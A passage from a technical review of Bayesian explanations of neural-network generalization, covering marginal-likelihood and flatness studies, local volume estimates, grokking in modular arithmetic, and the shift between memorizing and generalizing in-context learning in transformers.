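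Lotfi and colleagues then compared 25 convolutional and residual networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using the same kind of bowl approximation as Smith and Le. With a narrow prior over the weights, networks with a higher estimated marginal likelihood tended to be more accurate. With wider priors, the correlation became negative, although the prior's width had little effect on accuracy. This is a serious problem for using the estimate to choose an architecture. The implications for the true marginal likelihood are less clear, because the approximation covers only one minimum and heavily penalizes networks with many weights.

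As a partial remedy, they propose the conditional marginal likelihood, which leaves out the first terms of the sum and keeps

log P(D_m, ..., D_n | D_1, ..., D_(m-1))

The model learns from the first m - 1 examples without penalty and is then scored on the rest. For the curves, this measure favored the nine-frequency model. For the image networks, it correlated positively with accuracy regardless of the prior's width. The largest convolutional networks were outliers because they were accurate but overconfident, and correcting their confidence improved the correlation.

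Kirsch's reply, *Bayesian Model Selection* (2023), argues that the conditional marginal likelihood can fail in the same way as measures of training speed. A model may predict badly early on because its prior conflicts with the data, or later because it can't represent the true pattern. If one model has the better prior and another can get closer to the truth, the first may have the lower total loss even when the second ends up predicting better. The conditional version leaves the early terms out of this total, which helps only if the cutoff comes late enough. At the extreme, only the last term remains, and averaging it over different orders of the data gives leave-one-out cross-validation, a standard test on held-out examples. A later cutoff therefore makes the measure more reliable partly because it makes it more like an ordinary held-out test.

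These objections matter most when researchers compare different priors on the same data, and less when they keep the prior fixed and change the labels. Valle-Pérez and colleagues kept the prior fixed and found that the marginal likelihood fell as they randomized more of the labels. The PAC-Bayes bound guarantees a low average error when the marginal likelihood is high enough, but it doesn't guarantee a high error when the marginal likelihood is low.

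### Flatness and the prior probability of a function

The marginal likelihood is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit the training set, so it can't distinguish between two networks that both fit it. We can compare such networks using the prior probability P(f) of the function each one computes, because the ratio of these probabilities gives the posterior odds.

In *Why Flatness Does and Does Not Correlate with Generalization*, Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2021) compared P(f) with flatness, a more familiar predictor. They measured sharpness, the opposite of flatness, by how much the loss can rise within a small box around the trained weights. To get networks that fit the same training images but generalized differently, they added a varying number of mislabeled images, called an attack set, during training. Networks trained with a large attack set still labeled the original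 training images correctly but did badly on new ones. The networks learned to separate low digits from high ones in MNIST, with 500 training images, and cars from cats in CIFAR10, with 5,000.

Log P(f), estimated from the corresponding Gaussian process, closely tracked accuracy on new images for both a small fully connected network and ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network. Under plain SGD, flatness tracked accuracy more loosely. In the small network, the link between flatness and accuracy broke down under Adam and under Entropy-SGD, a method designed to find flat regions, but log P(f) still predicted accuracy well.

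Flatness can change even when the function doesn't. The researchers trained one network for another 1,000 passes after it had fitted every label. Its function and P(f) stayed the same while the weights moved into flatter regions. They also multiplied one layer's weights by 5.9 and divided the next layer's by the same number, which left the outputs unchanged but made the sharpness jump. Further training soon reversed the jump, so such weights may be unusual in practice. Flatness near one setting of the weights is at best a rough local guide to a function's total volume.

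The results show that P(f) can separate normal networks from ones that researchers have forced to store wrong labels. They give less evidence about the smaller differences between normally trained networks. The theory behind the correlation is also incomplete. A bound like the one for Guess and Check, with P(f) in place of p, limits the error of a function that fits the training data, but Zhang, Reid and colleagues know of no tight version for individual functions.

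### Estimating the volume around one network

The Gaussian process estimate describes infinitely wide networks and needs a discrete list of labels. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose instead start from the weights of a particular trained network and estimate the probability that weights drawn from the prior behave almost identically. They compare behavior by KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, averaged over a set of inputs, and usually set the cutoff at 0.01 nats (the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits). The region they measure, which they call the local volume, contains all weights reachable from the trained ones in a straight line without exceeding the cutoff.

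The basic estimator, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2020 for regions of low loss, works as follows:

1. Choose a random direction in the space of weights.
2. Search along it for the distance r at which the network's behavior reaches the cutoff.
3. Calculate how much of the region's volume this direction represents. For ordinary volume, this is proportional to r^n, where n is the number of weights. Scherlis and Belrose use the distribution of starting weights instead, so that directions with no effect on the output don't make the volume infinite.
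4. Repeat for many directions and average the results.

Raising lengths to the power n gives longer directions far more weight in the average. In the smallest network that Scherlis and Belrose studied, with 4,810 weights, a direction that is 1% longer counts about 10^21 times as much under ordinary volume. The longest sampled direction therefore almost entirely determines the estimate, and the directions that matter most are too rare to appear in a sample.

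An ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions with a radius of 1 along half its axes and 0.1 along the other half has the same volume as a ball with a radius of about 0.32. But almost every random direction has a component along the short axes and reaches the surface about 0.14 from the center. A typical volume estimate from such directions is therefore too small by a factor of about 10^352, and a few thousand more samples would hardly help.

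Scherlis and Belrose reduce this error by sampling more often from directions in which the network's behavior changes slowly, then correcting for the uneven sampling. They find these directions from the squared gradients that Adam records during training. The estimate can easily be far too low, but the chance that it is too high by a factor of k or more is at most 1/k. So when two versions of the method disagree, the larger estimate is almost certainly more accurate.

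For Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights, the estimated probability that a random draw from the starting distribution would land in the region is 1 in 10^(3.6 × 10^8). This is equivalent to about 39 bits per weight, more than the 32 bits that standard single-precision storage uses. Either the estimated probability is much too low or many of the trained weights lie far outside the usual range of starting weights.

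Nobody knows how close the estimates are to the true volumes. Using the full matrix of curvatures to choose directions should have helped. But in the smallest network it gave results similar to the basic estimator's, while using only the matrix's diagonal worked much better. Scherlis and Belrose suspect a form of overfitting but can't fully explain the difference. They suggest a slower method based on Langevin dynamics could provide a check.

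### Networks trained to generalize badly

Scherlis and Belrose trained two versions of an image network with 3.4 million weights on CIFAR-10 to test whether volume reveals poor generalization. They "poisoned" one version by adding a loss term that rewarded bad performance on a separate set of images. Both versions reached a low loss on the ordinary training images.

At the end of training, the poisoned network had the smaller local volume, as the Bayesian account predicts. The difference also appeared when the researchers measured behavior only on the ordinary training images, where the two networks performed equally well. The method might therefore detect hidden memorization without access to the data that caused it. The basic estimate for the normal network depended almost entirely on one outlying direction, but the improved estimator gave the same ranking.

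The poisoned network had the larger volume for much of training, until about step 30,000, when its performance on new images began to diverge sharply from its performance on the poison set. Scherlis and Belrose explain that the extra loss term slowed learning at first, and a network that has learned less takes less information to specify. Local volume also fell throughout the training of Pythia 31M. A large volume can therefore mean either that a network has found a simple rule or that it hasn't learned much yet, so comparing volumes is most informative when the networks fit their training data equally well.

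### Volume and the size of the training set

A network with a larger volume may generalize worse than another network that fits the same data. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) trained networks on different amounts of correctly labeled data and compared their volumes on a small part of it. They used the basic estimator with 500 directions and counted weights with a training loss below 0.1, instead of weights that behave like the original network.

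Fan and colleagues compared two networks that both fit the same 60 MNIST images, one trained on only those images and the other on the full set of 60,000. The network trained on 60 images had a much larger volume, measured by the loss on those images, but its accuracy on new digits was about 68%, compared with 98% for the other network. They found the same pattern on CIFAR10 and two other image datasets.

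This supports the claim that training finds solutions with large volumes, since training on 60 images never produces the more accurate network. But it contradicts the idea that a larger volume always means better generalization. A rough method of telling digits apart may need less precise weights than an accurate one, and 60 images aren't enough to rule out the rough method. Larger datasets rule out more of the rough solutions, leaving the accurate ones with the largest remaining volume.

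Fan and colleagues also trained networks on additional mislabeled images. Mislabeled data reduced the volume more than the same amount of correctly labeled data did, and on MNIST, adding about 3% was enough to reduce it noticeably. A small volume on the original training set may therefore mean that a network has learned an accurate rule from other data or that it has memorized errors. When only the training method changed, however, networks with larger volumes tended to be more accurate. Sharpness-aware minimization, which is designed to find flat regions, produced larger volumes and modest gains in accuracy.

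On the image tasks, the longest distance a network's weights could move before the loss exceeded the threshold followed a power law in the number of training examples. For a fully connected network on MNIST, the exponent was -0.18, so ten times as much data shortened this distance by about a third. In a network with 10,000 weights, that would shrink the volume by a factor of about 10^1800. Convolutional networks, which generalize better from the same data, had exponents closer to zero.

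The power law didn't hold for points on a spiral or for modular arithmetic. With enough data in these tasks, training sometimes found solutions with smaller volumes than solutions from larger datasets, though the differences were no larger than the variation between random starts. Fan and colleagues suggest that small solutions might be so numerous that their combined volume is larger than that of the large solutions. This is possible, since P(f) adds up every region that computes a function while the estimator measures only one. But without a way to count the regions, we can't tell from local volumes whether training favors functions with larger total volume.

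In modular arithmetic, volume shrank steadily between 500 and 5,000 passes through the data, while training loss barely changed and test accuracy eventually rose sharply. The generalizing solution therefore had a smaller measured volume than the earlier memorizing one. Fan and colleagues cite evidence that networks become easier to compress during grokking, so a solution can have a short description and still need precisely set weights. They measure the size of a region at a single loss threshold, which may rank memorizing and generalizing solutions differently than the local learning coefficient does.

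## Delayed generalization in small arithmetic tasks

In some small arithmetic tasks, a network first memorizes its training examples and later, in the same training run, learns the rule behind them. It fits every training example early on but does badly on new ones for a long time, and then begins to get almost all of them right. Alethea Power and colleagues reported this in 2022 and called it grokking. Since the posterior for a fixed training set stays the same during training, a Bayesian account has to explain why the function the network computes changes.

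### Addition modulo 113

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers between 0 and 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 + 20 makes 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got all the training pairs right, but it took around 10,000 passes through the data to get all the others right.

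The network is small enough that the researchers could work out how it adds. It turns each number into a set of angles, combines the sines and cosines of the angles for a and b, and scores each possible answer c with a sum of terms of the form

cos(2πk(a + b - c) / 113)

Each term reaches its maximum of 1 at the correct answer. With k = 1 alone, an answer off by one would score 0.998. But the network uses five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and if they count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and an answer off by one scores about -2. When the researchers kept only these five frequencies in the network's output, its loss fell by 70%. When they removed these five instead, its performance fell to chance.

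Because the researchers knew the final rule, they could look for it earlier in training. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorized and did not use the five frequencies. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, it gradually came to rely on the rule for the training examples, although the loss on new pairs hardly changed. Over the next few thousand passes, the remnants of the memorizing solution disappeared and the loss on new pairs dropped sharply. The change inside the network was much more gradual than its accuracy suggests. For thousands of passes the network contained both solutions, which complicates any account that assigns its weights to either a memorizing or a generalizing region.

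### The cost of memorizing

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue that a network switches from memorizing to generalizing because the two solutions need weights of different sizes. A network gives every possible answer a score, called a logit. Once all its training answers are right, it can still lower the loss by raising the logits of the correct answers, but this takes larger weights, which weight decay penalizes. They call a solution efficient if it produces large logits with a small weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. If the generalizing solution is more efficient, training can reduce the sum of the loss and the weight penalty by strengthening that solution and weakening the memorizing one.

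Varma and colleagues built a simulation from two fixed lookup tables, one memorizing and one generalizing, in which training adjusted only the strength of each. Grokking appeared when the generalizing table was more efficient but slower to learn. When it was more efficient but learned at the same speed as the memorizing table, the loss on new cases fell together with the training loss, so efficiency alone doesn't cause a delay. When the generalizing table was less efficient, the loss on new cases never fell.

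The rule for addition stays the same however many examples the network is trained on, whereas a memorizing solution has to store each new one. The two should therefore be equally efficient at some critical dataset size. In the 128-input example, the corresponding point was 20 labels.

To measure the efficiency of memorizing, Varma and colleagues trained networks on random labels. To measure the efficiency of the rule, they used networks whose logits came almost entirely from the trigonometric method after training on large datasets. As the dataset grew, the memorizing networks needed larger weights to produce the same logits, but the generalizing ones did not. Efficiency also varied considerably with the random starting weights, so the critical dataset size differs from run to run.

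The theory also predicts that a network can go back to memorizing. Varma and colleagues trained a network on all the pairs, then continued training it on only some of them. If the remaining set was small enough, accuracy on the removed pairs fell almost to zero, which they call ungrokking. The network lost a rule that still fit all of its training data, which is strong evidence that dataset size determines which solution training favors. As they had predicted, accuracy collapsed at nearly the same dataset size for different strengths of weight decay.

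Near the critical dataset size, the memorizing and generalizing solutions might coexist. Of 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 training examples, at least six ended with intermediate accuracy on new pairs, such as 83%. The theory allows this outcome but doesn't require it, and Varma and colleagues suspect that many of these runs would have generalized fully with more training.

### Weight decay as a prior

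The efficiency account makes no use of Bayes' rule, but weight decay corresponds to a Gaussian prior, as in Smith and Le's calculation of the evidence. Suppose training minimizes the average loss L(w) over D examples plus a penalty of α/2 times the squared weight norm. The weights that minimize this sum also maximize

exp(-D L(w)) × exp(-(Dα/2) ‖w‖²)

The first factor is the likelihood. The second is, up to a constant, the prior, which gives each weight a variance of 1/(Dα). If this variance is 1 and two solutions with the same loss have squared norms of 900 and 1,000, the posterior density at the solution with the smaller norm is e^50, or about 5 × 10^21, times that at the other.

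This correspondence has limits. If α stays fixed while the dataset grows, the implied prior becomes narrower, so comparing dataset sizes isn't quite the same as adding data under a fixed prior. Both research groups also used AdamW, which applies weight decay separately from its rescaled gradients, so the decay corresponds only roughly to a Gaussian prior.

A larger problem is that efficiency concerns the posterior density at the best weights for each solution, but a solution's posterior probability also depends on the volume around those weights. As in the 128-input example, the single most probable solution can be less probable than many memorizing ones combined. A network could therefore tend to learn efficient solutions without sampling from the posterior. The ungrokking results seem to fit a comparison of densities better than a comparison of total probabilities. Two solutions with the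 same loss and norm have equal densities at any strength of weight decay. If their volumes differ, the dataset size at which their total probabilities are equal would usually depend on that strength.

Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation depends on weight decay, although other researchers have observed grokking without it. They speculate that something else about gradient descent favors the same solutions. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without weight decay or another form of regularization.

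### Learning coefficients for the two solutions

If the generalizing solution fills more volume, the posterior could favor it even without a penalty on large weights. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* compares the solutions by their local learning coefficients, which are lower for simpler solutions. It derives formulas for these coefficients in two-layer networks that add modulo p using K hidden units, each of which squares its input.

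To describe the memorizing solution, the researchers keep the first layer at its random starting weights and train only the output layer. The coefficient is then between p(2p - 1)/2 and pK/2. For a generalizing solution that makes full use of the hidden units, it is K(3p - 1)/2. With p = 53 and K = 1,024, the memorizing coefficient is between about 2,783 and 27,136, and the generalizing one is 80,896.

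These formulas make the generalizing solution more complex than the memorizing one, but the explanation requires it to be less complex. The paper allows for a generalizing solution that effectively uses fewer hidden units, and that smaller number then replaces K. With p = 53, the solution would have to use at most 343 of the 1,024 units for its complexity to fall below the upper limit for memorizing, and at most 35 to fall below the lower limit. The comparison is also uneven because the memorizing formula ignores changes to the first layer.

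The researchers found more favorable evidence when they trained networks of this size from 100 random starts and estimated the coefficient throughout training, using only the training data. On average, the coefficient peaked and then fell as accuracy on new pairs improved, while training accuracy stayed the same. The average curvature of the loss also peaked and fell, but it rose again after the networks had generalized, while the coefficient kept falling. This suggests that the networks moved toward simpler solutions and that measuring curvature alone would have missed part of the change. In networks that had generalized, however, the final coefficient grew in proportion to the width, so wider networks don't seem to learn one small solution and leave their other units unused.

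### An abrupt change in the posterior

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, study the posterior itself instead of the path that training takes. They run Langevin dynamics until the distribution of weights settles. In their theory, the posterior for one hidden unit starts with a single peak, at weights unrelated to the target. As the data increase or the noise falls, further peaks appear at weights aligned with the target and eventually become as high as the first. Some units then align with the target while others don't, until nearly all align. Physicists call this kind of transition first-order when the competing peaks are already separate before one overtakes the other.

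To test the theory, Rubin and colleagues trained 200 networks on 3,000 examples of a target with a linear part and a cubic part. The networks began to learn the cubic part when the noise variance fell to about 0.18, and the change was sharper in larger versions of the problem. They estimated that the corresponding Gaussian process would need about 500,000 examples to learn the cubic part. The posterior of a finite network can therefore generalize much better than that of an infinitely wide one.

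For modular addition, numerical solutions of the theory's equations again show abrupt transitions as the noise decreases. The calculation includes every possible pair, so there are no new pairs on which a memorizing network could fail. At the transition, the network goes from having learned almost nothing about the sums to having learned the rule, whereas a grokking network already fits its training data before it generalizes. The calculation also varies the noise rather than the training time, so it doesn't predict how long a network trained at a fixed noise level will take to generalize.

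### More volume, but slow to reach

*Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* compares the volumes of memorizing and generalizing solutions in one-layer transformers. The networks learned x + y, x² + y or x³ + xy² + y modulo 67 from half of the 4,489 possible input pairs. The researchers measured these volumes with a version of the Wang-Landau method in which continuous weights move like particles. For x + y, this took 60 million steps and roughly 6,000 GPU hours.

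For x + y and x² + y, most of the volume at low training loss belonged to networks that generalized well. AdamW first reached low training loss in a much smaller region, where test accuracy was poor, and only later moved to the larger one. For x³ + xy² + y, the solutions with the most volume didn't generalize, and neither did the trained networks. This is another rule with a short formula but a relatively small volume in this architecture.

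Fan and colleagues found that volume shrinks during grokking, but they measured only the region around one trained network. The Wang-Landau method counts all networks with a given loss and accuracy, so the two results are compatible if there are many small generalizing regions. The count treats all weights within fixed bounds equally, so it doesn't use the distribution of starting weights that defines P(f).

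The researchers found no drop in volume between memorizing and generalizing, and conclude that grokking is not a first-order transition. They suggest that Rubin and colleagues reached a different conclusion because they studied different networks and data. However, a map of loss and accuracy can fail to show barriers, because two networks with nearly the same loss and accuracy may be far apart in weight space, with much worse networks between them.

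One study compares grokking to the behavior of glass. A liquid that cools too quickly solidifies in a disordered state, then rearranges very slowly. In the same way, training lowers the loss so fast that the network gets stuck in a memorizing solution, where small gradients slow further change. When the researchers held the weight norm at 30, the delay almost disappeared, and AdamW stayed close to the solutions with the most volume. They also designed WanD, an optimizer that moves toward large volumes using only the training loss. It learned addition in about 2,000 steps with almost no delay, even though the weight norm grew to about 175, so generalizing doesn't require small weights. This doesn't contradict Varma and colleagues, who measure the norm needed for a given logit, because WanD has no weight decay to keep the logits small.

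Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the comparison with glass in *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* by tracking a network's weights during training on x² + y. Within about 100 passes, the distance the weights moved over 20 passes fell from around 1 to around 0.01. Copies of the network given slightly different noise stayed on nearly the same path while they memorized.

Chan and colleagues then disturbed the networks with a method that physicists use to speed up simulations of glass. Whenever a layer's weights were moving in an almost straight line, they swapped the values of random pairs of weights in that layer. They undid a swap if it raised the training loss above its value at the start of training. With these swaps, networks generalized after about 650 passes, compared with about 3,000 for AdamW at its fastest settings. Adding strong random noise to the weights also shortened the delay.

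Swapping two weights in a layer leaves the layer's norm unchanged, so the swaps themselves can't act as weight decay. Each swap moves the network to an equally probable point under a Gaussian prior with one variance per layer. The speedup supports the idea that the networks had been stuck, and is what one would expect if generalizing solutions fill most of the nearby space. But the rule for accepting swaps depends only on whether the loss is too high, not on the posterior probability of the new weights. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether runs end at each solution as often as the posterior predicts.

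### Destination and arrival time

A posterior that favors the rule can explain why networks eventually generalize, but not when. Nanda and colleagues' network would fail on most new pairs if we stopped training after 5,000 passes, but would get nearly all of them right if we stopped after 15,000. How often runs end at each function therefore can't match the same posterior at both times. Mingard and colleagues stopped most of their image experiments as soon as a network made no training errors. Stopping then in modular addition would produce mostly memorizing networks, even if the posterior strongly favored the rule. The agreement they found between SGD and the posterior may therefore depend on tasks in which the first solution to fit the training data usually generalizes.

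To predict the delay, one needs a theory of how the weights move. *How to explain grokking* (2024) borrows a formula for the speed of chemical reactions, in which the waiting time is roughly proportional to

exp(β(F₁ - F₀))

Here F₀ is the free energy of the region where the network first fits the data, F₁ is the free energy of the region it must reach to generalize, and β is larger when there is less noise. More training data leaves fewer ways to memorize, which raises F₀ and should shorten the delay exponentially. For example, if every 100 additional examples lowered the exponent by 1, then 1,000 more would make the delay about 22,000 times shorter. More data does shorten the delay, but Varma and colleagues report that the delay grows even faster than exponentially as the dataset shrinks.

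The formula also assumes that the weights move randomly among solutions that fit the data. Nanda and colleagues used all the training data at every step, so their runs had no batch noise to cause this movement. Their weight decay shrank any weight that received no gradient by 0.1% per step, halving it about every 700 steps. Weaker weight decay made grokking take much longer. In these runs, the delay seems to depend more on how quickly weight decay removes the memorizing solution than on how soon the weights reach the rule by chance.

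### Grokking without two solutions

A late rise in test accuracy doesn't always mean that a network has switched solutions. Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, found the same pattern in a model that only has to learn a weighted sum of its inputs. They counted an output as correct if its squared error was below a fixed threshold. The training loss and the loss on new data both fall smoothly, but the training loss crosses the threshold first. If λ is the number of inputs divided by the number of training examples (not the learning coefficient) and η is the learning rate, the delay for a very strict threshold is about

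log(1 / (1 - √λ)) / (2η(1 - √λ)²)

With 1,000 inputs and a learning rate of 0.01, this gives about 41 steps for 10,000 examples and about 56,000 steps for 1,111 examples. In both cases there are more examples than weights, so only the correct weights fit the training data exactly, and the model has no memorizing solution to leave. Nothing special happens to the weights when the loss crosses the threshold.

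Accuracy curves alone are weak evidence for a Bayesian account of grokking. The evidence from modular addition is better because Nanda and colleagues identified the rule inside the network and tracked its growth, and because the loss on new pairs stayed high for thousands of passes instead of falling steadily. Ungrokking would also be hard to explain as an effect of the accuracy threshold.

Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, analyze a model between these two cases. One input feature always reveals the correct label but has a weak signal, while many stronger features are random noise. The model quickly uses the noise to get most training labels right and only slowly learns the useful feature. If there are more examples than noise features, the model can't fit the labels exactly from noise alone, so the remaining training loss pushes it toward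 the useful feature even without weight decay.

Weight decay can prevent generalization in this model, because a weak signal needs large weights to have much effect. With 400 examples, 360 noise features and a signal of strength 0.01, weight decay of 0.001 drives the useful feature's contribution to zero. In Bayesian terms, a prior that favors small weights can favor memorizing when the rule depends on a weak signal. Whether weight decay helps therefore depends on the task, and its success in modular addition doesn't show that small weights generally correspond to simple rules.

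Grokking also occurs outside neural networks. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* cites work by Miller, O'Neill and Bui, who observed similar delays in Gaussian processes and linear regression. A Gaussian process has no hidden units in which a circuit could form, so competing circuits can't explain every case. For regression with a fixed prior, a formula gives the posterior of a Gaussian process without any training. A delay can arise only if something else changes step by step, such as the settings that determine which inputs count as similar. Those settings define the prior, so the process may generalize late because its prior has changed, whereas a grokking network changes its solution while the prior stays fixed.

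## Transformers trained on a limited set of tasks

Transformers trained on a limited set of tasks can generalize first and memorize later, the reverse of what happens in modular addition. Aaditya Singh and colleagues described this pattern as transience in 2023.

The experiments concern in-context learning, in which a network works out a task from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed. For example, a language model given several English words with their French translations, followed by one more English word, can often translate the last word.

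### Two priors over tasks

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, studied a much simpler case, linear regression. Each task is a list of eight numbers, w. An example is an input x, also a list of eight numbers, and an output y, which is the weighted sum w·x plus random noise of variance 0.25. The transformer receives up to 16 examples of one task and predicts each output from the examples before it and the current input. Before training, the researchers drew D tasks from a standard normal distribution, and every training sequence used one of them with new inputs and noise.

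The best prediction depends on the prior over tasks. The memorizing predictor assumes that the task is one of the D training tasks, all equally likely beforehand. It estimates w as an average of the training tasks, in which task w_i has a weight proportional to

exp(-Σ (y_j - w_i·x_j)² / 2σ²)

The sum runs over the examples seen so far, and σ² is the noise variance. The generalizing predictor assumes instead that the task came from the normal distribution that produced the training tasks. Its estimate is ridge regression, a standard method that fits the examples while keeping w small:

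w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

The rows of X are the inputs seen so far, and y lists their outputs.

Suppose a task is a single number, a slope, and the training tasks have slopes of 1 and 3. If every example has x = 1 and happens to contain no noise, the two predictors estimate the slope as follows.

| True slope | Examples seen | Memorizing estimate | Generalizing estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (a training task) | 1 | 3.00 | 2.40 |
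| 3 (a training task) | 5 | 3.00 | 2.86 |
| 2.2 (a new task) | 1 | 2.66 | 1.76 |
| 2.2 (a new task) | 5 | 3.00 | 2.10 |

The memorizing predictor identifies the training task from a single example. On the new task, more examples only increase the probability it assigns to a wrong slope.

### What the training loss favors

Müller, Hollmann and Hutter (2024), in *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations*, argue that when training never repeats an example, a network should learn to approximate a Bayesian posterior. They consider the usual loss, the negative logarithm of the probability q(y|x) that the network gives to the correct output. Averaged over all the data, this loss equals

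constant + average KL divergence between p(y|x) and q(y|x)

where x is the whole input, including the examples, and p(y|x) is the true distribution of the output given that input. The KL divergence is zero only if the two distributions are the same. A flexible enough network that reached the lowest possible loss would therefore compute p(y|x), which averages over the tasks that could have produced the examples. With squared error, as in the regression experiments, it would compute the mean of that distribution.

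In the experiments of Raventós and colleagues, every training sequence comes from one of the D training tasks, so the memorizing predictor has the lowest possible loss.

A prior limited to the training tasks can still give sensible predictions for other tasks. Müller and colleagues trained small transformers on large but finite sets of functions, for which they could calculate the exact posterior. A network trained only on step functions predicted a smooth slope when its examples lay along one. The exact posterior does the same, because many steps in different places are about equally plausible. A network trained on sine curves and straight lines could fit a slightly sloped sine curve, which was in neither group. Longer training brought the predictions closer to the posterior, with diminishing returns.

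This kind of generalization can disappear as examples accumulate. Müller and colleagues consider a fair coin and a prior that allows only coins that land heads 30% or 60% of the time. With equal prior odds, the predicted probability of heads starts at 45%, close to the true 50%. After 100 tosses, the odds typically favor the 60% coin by about 800 to 1, and the predicted probability is close to 60%.

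The networks also departed from the posterior in some cases. When the examples were very improbable under the prior, a network did something like copying the nearest example. The architecture also couldn't count identical inputs, so its prediction for a coin stayed the same however many heads in a row it was given.

### The task-diversity threshold

Raventós and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on 128 million sequences and varied the number of tasks. With up to about 64 tasks, the network performed like the memorizing predictor. With more tasks, it did better than that predictor on new tasks and worse on the training tasks. With 32,768 tasks, it was about as accurate on new tasks as ridge regression, although it had seen about 3,900 sequences from each training task.

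The network might not have had enough training to memorize so many tasks. To check this, the researchers trained it on more sequences from the same tasks. This made the network less like ridge regression when there were 2^10 to 2^14 tasks, but more like it when there were 2^15 or more, even though the memorizing predictor would have had a lower training loss. The researchers call the point between 2^14 and 2^15 the task-diversity threshold.

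They also considered whether the transformer had memorized the tasks imprecisely. They replaced each task in the memorizing predictor's prior with a small cloud of similar tasks and chose the cloud size that worked best on new tasks, but the transformer still did better than this predictor.

The threshold rose roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions, from about 2^14 tasks in 8 dimensions to 2^16 in 32. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold but also made the networks less accurate. In a smaller, four-layer network, adding or widening layers raised the threshold. These results fit the idea that a bias toward simple solutions limits memorization, and that this bias is weaker in larger networks.

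Raventós and colleagues conclude that Bayesian inference with a prior on the training tasks can't fully explain in-context learning. They call the behavior above the threshold "non-Bayesian" because it doesn't match that prior, although ridge regression is exactly Bayesian under the wider prior. Their results don't explain why a network trained on a finite set of tasks would behave as if it had the wider prior.

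### A posterior over predictors

Wurgaft and colleagues apply Bayes' rule at two levels. The memorizing and generalizing predictors each use it to infer the task from the examples in a sequence. The researchers then treat the two predictors as competing hypotheses, and training as evidence about which one to use.

They tested this in the urn setting, in linear regression and in a classification task. In classification, the input is a series of noisy items with binary labels, followed by an unlabeled item that is another noisy version of one of them. The memorizing predictor ignores the series and looks up the label among the items stored from training. The generalizing predictor finds the most similar items in the series and copies their labels. Task diversity here is the number of distinct items.

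In each setting, the researchers varied D from 4 to 4,096 and trained for 100,000 steps. After an early period, the transformers' outputs lay close to one predictor or the other, or somewhere in between. Written as a formula, the weighted average that they propose for the output is

output = p × M + (1 - p) × G

where M and G are the predictions of the memorizing and generalizing predictors and p is the posterior probability of the memorizing one. If M gives a red ball a probability of 0.8, G gives it 0.6 and p is 0.25, the transformer should give it 0.65.

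The log posterior odds, log(p / (1 - p)), are

η = γN^(1-α) ΔL - C

N is the number of training steps. ΔL is the generalizing predictor's average loss on the training tasks minus the memorizing predictor's, so it is almost always positive. C, the complexity term, is the prior's penalty on the memorizing predictor for its greater complexity. The constants α and γ determine how quickly training adds evidence.

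An ideal Bayesian learner would use every new sequence fully, so its evidence would grow in proportion to the number of training steps, N. Real networks learn less from each step as training goes on, and their loss often falls as a power law, with an excess loss of A/N^α after N steps. Wurgaft and colleagues sum this excess over training to get an effective amount of data proportional to N^(1-α). If α is 0.5, four times as many steps provide only twice as much evidence.

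The complexity term is

C = (K_M^β - K_G^β) log 2

where K_M and K_G are estimates of the predictors' Kolmogorov complexity in bits. To obtain them, the researchers took the Python code for each predictor together with any data it needs, such as the table of training urns. They compressed this bundle with four standard programs and kept the smallest result. The memorizing predictor's table grows with D, and so does its complexity. The generalizing predictor needs no table.

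The exponent β accounts for the difference between the length of a program and the difficulty of implementing it in a transformer. If one predictor takes 10,000 bits and the other almost none, the penalty in log odds is about 6,900 with β = 1 and about 69 with β = 0.5.

Transience follows from the formula because the complexity term dominates while N is small.

### When memorizing takes over

The two predictors are equally probable when η is zero, which happens after

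N* = (C / γΔL)^(1/(1-α))

steps. If α is 0.5, the exponent is 2, and doubling the complexity term quadruples the crossover time. More tasks also tend to shrink the loss gap ΔL, because a large enough set of training tasks resembles the distribution it came from. The table shows some made-up values. In the first two columns of crossover times, γΔL stays at 0.1. In the last, it starts at 0.1 and falls by 20% each time the complexity term doubles.

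| Complexity term C | Crossover if α = 0 | Crossover if α = 0.5 | Crossover if α = 0.5 and the loss gap shrinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 20 | 200 | 40,000 | 62,500 |
| 40 | 400 | 160,000 | about 391,000 |
| 80 | 800 | 640,000 | about 2,441,000 |

Any positive α makes the crossover time grow faster than the complexity term, but not necessarily faster than the number of tasks. If K_M is proportional to D and the loss gap is constant, the crossover time grows roughly as D^(β/(1-α)), which is slower than D when β is less than 1 - α.

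In the urn experiments, Wurgaft and colleagues found that the crossover time grew faster than the number of urns. To observe the crossover, they extended training to up to 2 million steps with 256 urns and up to 10 million with 512. In these two longest experiments, the transformers moved toward memorizing more slowly than the formula predicted.

### How well the formula fits

The researchers fitted α, β and γ to the transformers' outputs separately for each of 72 maps. Each map combines 11 training runs and covers all the combinations of training time and task diversity for one setting, network width, context length and number of dimensions. The researchers used 80% of the combinations for fitting and the rest for testing.

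The formula predicted the outputs very well, with a mean R² of 0.97 in regression, a mean agreement of 0.92 in classification, and a mean rank correlation of 0.97 in the urn task. The fitted posterior probability p also correlated at 0.98 or higher with a separate measure of how close the transformer was to each predictor.

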